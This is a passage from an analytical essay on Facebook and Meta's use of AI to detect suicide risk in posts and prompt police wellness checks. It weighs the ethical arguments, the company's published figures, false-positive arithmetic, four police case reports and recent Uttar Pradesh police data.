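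Prothro does not discuss Meta's system, but she proposes an alternative to compare it with. An app would first tell the user what it had detected, and then offer a helpline, the emergency services or a trusted person of the user's choice. It could alert a psychiatrist only if the user had agreed in advance. Facebook's milder response, a message with support options, is already close to the app's first steps. Requiring agreement in advance would rule out most of the wellness checks that Facebook starts on its own initiative, including those for people in no state to ask for help.

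Meta has since introduced an alert that goes to people the user knows. According to Meta, Instagram notifies parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time.

### The bystander and the bridge company

Toomey's main argument was that Facebook's system is emergency help, and that only the treatment that comes later is medicine. Toomey, who had once worked for the police at Cornell University, described finding people in immediate danger as "basically a law enforcement function". Friends, neighbours and passers-by already call the police when they are worried about someone, but they miss many people and raise many false alarms, so software would only have to be slightly better to be an improvement.

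In *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence* (2022), the philosophers Aurélie Halsband and Bert Heinrichs also begin with a bystander. They imagine Alice, who is crossing a deserted bridge when she sees Bob on the wrong side of the railing. She ought to help him, and she does. They then imagine Dave, whose company maintains bridges and watches them through cameras to spot damage. Dave sees Carol climb over a railing.

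To decide what Dave owes Carol, they use five conditions from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Leaving aside special ties such as friendship or a contract, a person has a duty of rescue only if all five are met:

1. **Someone's life, health or other basic interest is at serious risk.** Carol's life clearly is. The author of a post may be in equal danger, but words are usually weaker evidence than a person standing behind a railing.
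2. **The rescuer's action is necessary, alone or together with others' actions.** Dave may be the only one who has seen Carol. A post may have many readers, although they do not always report it.
3. **The action will probably prevent the harm.** A quick call could well save Carol. Whether Facebook's calls usually save people is much harder to establish.
4. **The action does not put significant risks, costs or burdens on the rescuer.** A phone call costs Dave almost nothing, while a permanent watch over every bridge would be expensive.
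5. **The expected benefit to the person outweighs any harm or cost to the rescuer.** Carol's life easily outweighs a phone call.

Halsband and Heinrichs conclude that Dave must call the emergency services when he happens to see someone in danger, but has no duty to watch for such people or to run a rescue service. They likewise conclude that Facebook should alert the authorities to cases it becomes aware of but has no duty to search for them, mainly because nobody can expect a private company to bear the cost. They also reject two arguments for a stronger duty, saying that Facebook "friends" are not close enough to create the obligations of real friendship, and that the evidence that social media causes suicidal thoughts was too weak to make the company responsible on that ground.

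The burden on the rescuer seems the weakest reason for this conclusion. Halsband and Heinrichs allow that Dave might reasonably have to turn a camera slightly if that helped him see people in danger. Facebook already stored every post and had software that could read it, so adding a classifier was arguably closer to turning a camera than to building a new network. The third condition gives a better reason, because a duty to search is hard to defend without good evidence that searching saves people. The five conditions include the burden on the rescuer but omit the loss of privacy for millions of people who are in no danger.

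Halsband and Heinrichs discuss privacy when they ask whether Facebook may do more than its duty. In their example, Dave installs better cameras, has staff watch them day and night, and goes to the bridges himself. He lacks a rescue worker's training, and no professional rule stops him from telling others what he has seen, however generous his effort looks. Halsband and Heinrichs argue that he should have taken his idea to the public authorities. In their view, a company may search for suicidal people only if no morally better option exists and the search restricts people's autonomy as little as possible.

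Halsband and Heinrichs derive two requirements from this. The first is that independent experts must test how well the software works, including whether it makes more mistakes about minorities. Facebook would not have to publish its code, since a regulator could examine it privately, as regulators do with new medicines. The second is that the staff who handle cases must keep them confidential, as emergency workers do. Halsband and Heinrichs also suggest that users explicitly accept, in the terms of service, that Facebook may call the emergency services.

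Toomey's comparison with a bystander works best for the last step, when a reviewer who has read an apparent farewell message calls for help. It is hard to see why the reviewer should need the author's permission to do so when a friend would not. The comparison fails for the first step, the search, because a bystander comes across one person by chance and does not inspect everyone to find that person. Toomey could answer that the search is valuable because bystanders miss people. That may be true, but it is an argument from results, and the comparison does not support it.

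Dave is a closer match because he owns a system that shows him things other people cannot see. But the case for notice and an opt-out is stronger on Facebook than on the bridge, because a bridge is a public place and many posts are meant only for friends. Dave also has no practical way to ask everyone who crosses the bridge whether they mind being watched for signs of suicide, while Facebook could ask all its users through their accounts, or at least tell them, before anyone is in danger.

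Consent would still leave users dependent on the company's good conduct. Celedonia and colleagues therefore proposed that regulators treat Facebook as an "information fiduciary", the legal scholar Jack Balkin's term for a company that must act in the interest of the people whose data it holds. A duty of care might oblige Facebook to have a competent third party test the software for safety and effectiveness. Duties of loyalty and confidentiality would restrict what it did with the results. Unlike consent, these duties would protect even users who never read the terms. They would not settle whether Facebook should scan posts at all, because a company acting loyally might still decide to do so. Mark Zuckerberg raised this difficulty in a 2019 conversation at Harvard Law School, where he called the fiduciary idea "intuitive" but asked who gets to decide what is in people's best interests.

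Halsband and Heinrichs would give much of that decision to public bodies, which they say must set the conditions under which companies may do this work. *Online Safety When Considering Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content*, a focus-group study of young people, policy makers and social media professionals, found no consensus on how much responsibility each group should carry. Meta says it regularly consults suicide-prevention experts, but its public description of the system mentions neither an independent evaluation of the software nor a duty of confidentiality for the staff who review these posts.

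## What is known of the results

Facebook gave three public counts of the wellness checks it prompted during the program's first year. In November 2017, Rosen reported more than 100 in a month that began with proactive detection, and wrote that this did not include those from users' reports. In September 2018, Card gave a total of more than 1,000 since the work began, counted the same way. Two months later, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that in the past year Facebook had "helped first responders quickly reach around 3,500 people", according to The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018). Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, gave MPR News the same number for the same period.

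Card's total and the 3,500 are hard to reconcile. A little over 1,000 checks in ten or eleven months is about 100 a month, the same rate as in Rosen's first month. If Card's total was up to date, and if the 3,500 also covers only checks that began with the software, then Facebook started about 2,500 of them in the 68 days before MPR News published Davis's remarks. That is 37 a day, compared with an average of about three a day before then.

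Either assumption could be wrong. Card may have used an old count, and "over 1,000" would also be true of 3,000. Or the 3,500 may include checks that began with users' reports. Zuckerberg did not mention software in the quoted sentence, but Davis cited the number as a sign of how well the technology was working, and MPR News reported that the number excluded users' reports. Facebook gave no breakdown with these figures that would resolve the question. The software had led to more than 1,000 checks by September 2018, and the 3,500 is best read as an upper estimate for November.

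### The claim about speed

Rosen claimed that urgent reports reached local authorities twice as quickly as other reports. He was comparing the reports that the software had picked as most concerning with all the rest, and the two groups would probably have reached authorities at different speeds anyway.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before Facebook had ranking software, its reviewers took 10 minutes to call the police about an explicit farewell and 20 minutes about an ambiguous post, which was harder to judge. If the software then marked explicit farewells as urgent and had no other effect, Facebook could truthfully announce that marked reports go to the police twice as quickly as others, although nobody would get help any sooner.

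To show that the ranking caused the speedup, Facebook would have to compare equally urgent reports with and without it. It could have ranked a random half of incoming reports, left the other half in order of arrival, and measured how long the serious cases in each half took to reach the police. This test would also count urgent reports that the software ranked too low, which may wait longer than they did before. Rosen gave no times, so "twice as quickly" could mean a saving of two minutes or two hours. He also announced another tool in the same post, for finding first responders' contact details, which would speed up calls regardless of the queue's order.

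The ranking very likely helped, since a long queue is better with the urgent cases at the front than in random order, but the size of the gain is unknown.

### What happened after the calls

The counts of wellness checks measure how often Facebook's staff raised an alarm, regardless of what responders found. Responders may find someone in danger whom nobody else would have reached, but they may also find someone whose family is already there, who was never at risk, or who has died.

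Emily Cain, a Facebook spokeswoman, told Marks that "most of the time we do not know the outcome" because first responders usually keep it confidential, though they occasionally report back. The company told The New York Times that, for privacy reasons, it did not track outcomes. Marks could not establish whether Facebook used the few outcomes it heard about to improve the software.

The outcomes of using AI to detect suicide risk can be studied. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to scan veterans' medical records for signs of risk, and offers appointments and other services to those it identifies. Preliminary findings showed fewer deaths among veterans in the program than among those outside it, according to The New York Times, though the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the result.

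Facebook also declined to publish an accuracy rate. Davis told MPR News that too much detail about how the AI works could let people "play games with the system". That is a reason to keep the telltale phrases and their weights secret, but a poor reason to withhold the share of flags that are correct, since nobody could use that figure to fool the software. Cain told Marks that the company audited its decisions on suicide and self-injury as it did for other content, but would not elaborate.

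Facebook's only public claim about the AI's accuracy came from Vanessa Callison-Burch, who said it was more accurate than users' reports. She explained in BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Using Artificial Intelligence To Help Prevent Suicide* that people whose posts the AI flagged were more likely to be sent support resources than people whom other users reported. So "accurate" meant that Facebook's reviewers agreed with the software more often than with users.

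Marks objects that the software learned only to agree with reviewers, because its training labels came from them. He thinks it may only predict "what its users and content moderators perceive to be suicide risk". If reviewers regularly misread a certain kind of dry humour, the software will learn the same mistake, and an audit by the same reviewers will not reveal it.

The objection is correct, but it matters little when the aim is only to show trained readers the posts they would want to see. For that purpose, the system should learn to predict the readers' judgment.

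Training on real outcomes would not have made the problem easy either. The Vanderbilt researchers whom Marks cites had records of suicide attempts. They measured their model by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random patient who went on to attempt suicide as higher risk than a random patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. For first attempts, their model's AUC was 0.82 a week beforehand and 0.75 about two years beforehand, so even at its best it ranked nearly one pair in five in the wrong order.

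Marks cites a US government estimate that 9.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2015 and that about 1.4 million, or one in seven of them, attempted it. So even when a reviewer correctly recognises suicidal thoughts in a post, the person who wrote it usually will not attempt suicide. That person may still need help, though perhaps not from the police.

### How rare cases produce false positives

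Very few posts on Facebook are suicidal, and this makes precision hard to achieve even for a good classifier. A hypothetical example shows how large the effect is. Take 1 million posts, of which 100 are true cases, and a classifier that catches 90 percent of the true cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other posts. It finds 90 of the 100. It also flags 1 percent of the remaining 999,900 posts, which is 9,999. Its precision is therefore:

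90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = about 0.9 percent

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Suppose the engineers cut the share of wrongly flagged posts to 0.01 percent and still catch 90 true cases.

| Hypothetical classifier | True cases flagged | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 1% of other posts | 90 | 9,999 | about 0.9% |
| Wrongly flags 0.01% of other posts | 90 | about 100 | about 47% |

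The first classifier handles 99 percent of all posts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.99 percent of the time. In practice, the second classifier would probably also miss more true cases than the first.

Facebook's reviewers screen the flagged posts before the police are contacted, so the odds that a wellness check is justified differ from these odds. Suppose the reviewers escalate every true case and only 1 percent of the false positives. With the first classifier, the police would then visit 90 people at risk and 100 who are not. With the second, they would visit 90 at risk and one who is not. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because the harmless posts they see are the ones that most resemble suicidal posts. With the first classifier, they would also have to read 111 harmless posts for every suicidal one, which could easily make them careless.

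Facebook's real classifier could be close to either row or to neither. In describing it, Facebook engineers wrote that they wanted to keep false positives away from reviewers, but they did not report how often false positives occurred.

### Four police reports

The New York Times used public-records requests to obtain police reports on four cases in which Facebook had called the police. The reports show what happened after the calls, but four cases are too few to give a success rate.

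In May 2017 a teenager in Macon, Georgia, broadcast her suicide attempt live. Facebook called after officers had found her at home, and she survived. In Mashpee, Massachusetts, a neighbouring police department alerted a dispatcher to another live broadcast just before 5:16 a.m. on 23 August 2017. Officers reached the man's home within minutes, but he had no pulse. Facebook called at 6:09, almost an hour after that warning.

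Both cases occurred after the US test had begun but before Rosen's announcement, so they are evidence about the system he was about to expand. In both, Facebook's call came too late to make a difference.

A call from Facebook did help police in Rock Hill, South Carolina, in May 2018. Two viewers had already told them that a man was broadcasting a suicide attempt, but neither knew where he was. A Facebook employee described the trees and a street sign in the video and gave the latitude and longitude of the man's phone. The man tried to flee, but officers found him and got him to a hospital. The call helped because Facebook had access to the phone's location. The police could have used that information without any detection software, since the viewers had already reported the danger.

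The fourth case was in an Ohio town, shortly before the newspaper published its article at the end of 2018. A woman had posted that she was walking home and intended to kill herself when she arrived. Facebook called the police, and an officer soon found her. She denied having suicidal thoughts. The officer did not believe her, said she had to go to a hospital either voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there for an evaluation. Without the result of that evaluation, it is impossible to tell whether she was a false positive or was hiding a real intention from the officer.

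The New York Times did not report whether software or a user alerted Facebook in any of the four cases, so none of them is evidence for or against proactive detection in particular.

### Harm from wellness checks

The Ohio case shows that a wellness check can take away a person's freedom to refuse. Marks is also concerned about violence. Police in Dallas shot and killed Jason Harrison in 2014 after his mother asked them to help take him to a hospital for psychiatric care. In January 2018 an officer killed John Albers, a high-school student, after a 911 caller said that Albers had threatened suicide during a video chat. Four months later, people who had seen worrying tweets by Chelsea Manning, a former US Army intelligence analyst, called the police, and officers entered her apartment with guns drawn.

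None of Marks's examples of police violence began with Facebook's software. They show that a visit meant to help can end in a death, but not how often, since Marks picked them because they went wrong. The danger is the same when a friend, rather than Facebook, makes the call. The software changes the number of visits and, depending on its precision and the reviewers' care, the share of them made to people who were never at risk.

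Marks also argues that a needless hospital stay may raise the risk of suicide, because confinement can be traumatic. He cites research showing that the risk is higher shortly after people enter or leave a psychiatric hospital. This is weak evidence for his point, because hospitals admit people who seem to be in danger, so one would expect a high risk around the time of a stay even if the stay helped.

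Most false positives probably do much less harm than this. Gregory Simon, a researcher who has studied suicide prediction from medical records, compares them to false alarms from a car's blind-spot warning, which delay the driver only for a moment. Marks accepts the comparison for mild responses, such as a referral to counselling, but rejects it for a visit from the police. Facebook told The New York Times that its reviewers called emergency services in only a minority of cases. If so, a mistake usually led to an unwanted message with helpline numbers, and most of the serious harm came from the few thousand cases in which reviewers called emergency services.

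### Reviewer shortages in 2020

Facebook's work on suicide still depended heavily on people when the pandemic began. It sent its reviewers home in March 2020 and relied more on software. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, wrote that with fewer reviewers Facebook and Instagram had acted on fewer items of suicide and self-injury content, though they had prioritized the most harmful. Facebook acted on 911,000 items between April and June, down from 1.7 million in the previous quarter, according to the Denbighshire Free Press. Instagram's number fell from 1.3 million to 275,000, Gizmodo reported. These are drops of 46 and 79 percent.

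The figures cover content that the company acted on under its rules. Those rules allow posts that only express suicidal feelings, so the figures do not show that calls to the police also fell. The current edition of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* has the same limit, as it tracks the prevalence of rule-breaking content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders and how much of it Meta acts on.

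### The system in 2026 and the police figures from India

Meta was still running the system in 2026. On its suicide-prevention page, Meta claims that its alerts to emergency services "have saved lives", but gives no number of lives, alerts or checks. The company has also extended detection to its AI chatbots, which it trains to recognise when a user might be considering suicide and to direct that person to a crisis helpline or a professional organisation. Meta does not mention any call to emergency services in its account of the chatbots.

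The largest recent figures come from the police in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. Since 2022, Meta has alerted a social media centre at the state's police headquarters to posts that suggest suicide or self-harm. The police say these alerts helped them save 3,011 people between January 2023 and the end of May 2026, according to Rediff's *UP Police-Meta Coordination Saves Life After Instagram Suicide Alert* (2026). The total had reached 4,237 by 10 November, according to a Telugu-language report by the news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026).

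Those totals imply that the police counted about 2.4 people a day up to the end of May and about 7.5 a day after that. Meta may have begun sending many more alerts, the police may have begun counting more generously, or one of the totals may be wrong. Neither outlet explained the difference.

Some individual cases are persuasive. On 7 June 2026 Meta sent an alert about a 25-year-old man in Meerut at 6:53 p.m. Police reached his home within eight minutes, found him in a critical condition and took him to a hospital, where he improved. On 24 November an alert led police in Ghaziabad to a 19-year-old, again within eight minutes. He was unconscious but survived after hospital treatment. Both men were clearly in danger, while it is unclear whether the woman in Ohio was. Relatives might have found the men in time without the alerts, but a delay could easily have been fatal.

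The total is much less informative, because the police have not defined "saved". Marks reports that non-fatal suicide attempts may be 20 to 25 times as common as deaths. If all 4,237 people had been about to attempt suicide, and if that worldwide ratio applied to them, roughly 160 to 200 of them would have died without help. The real number could be higher, since police found some of these people already close to death, or lower, since others may not have been going to attempt suicide. Even 160 lives would be a large benefit from one state. It is unclear how much of that benefit would be due to proactive detection, because neither outlet reported how many of the alerts began with Meta's software and how many with a worried friend.
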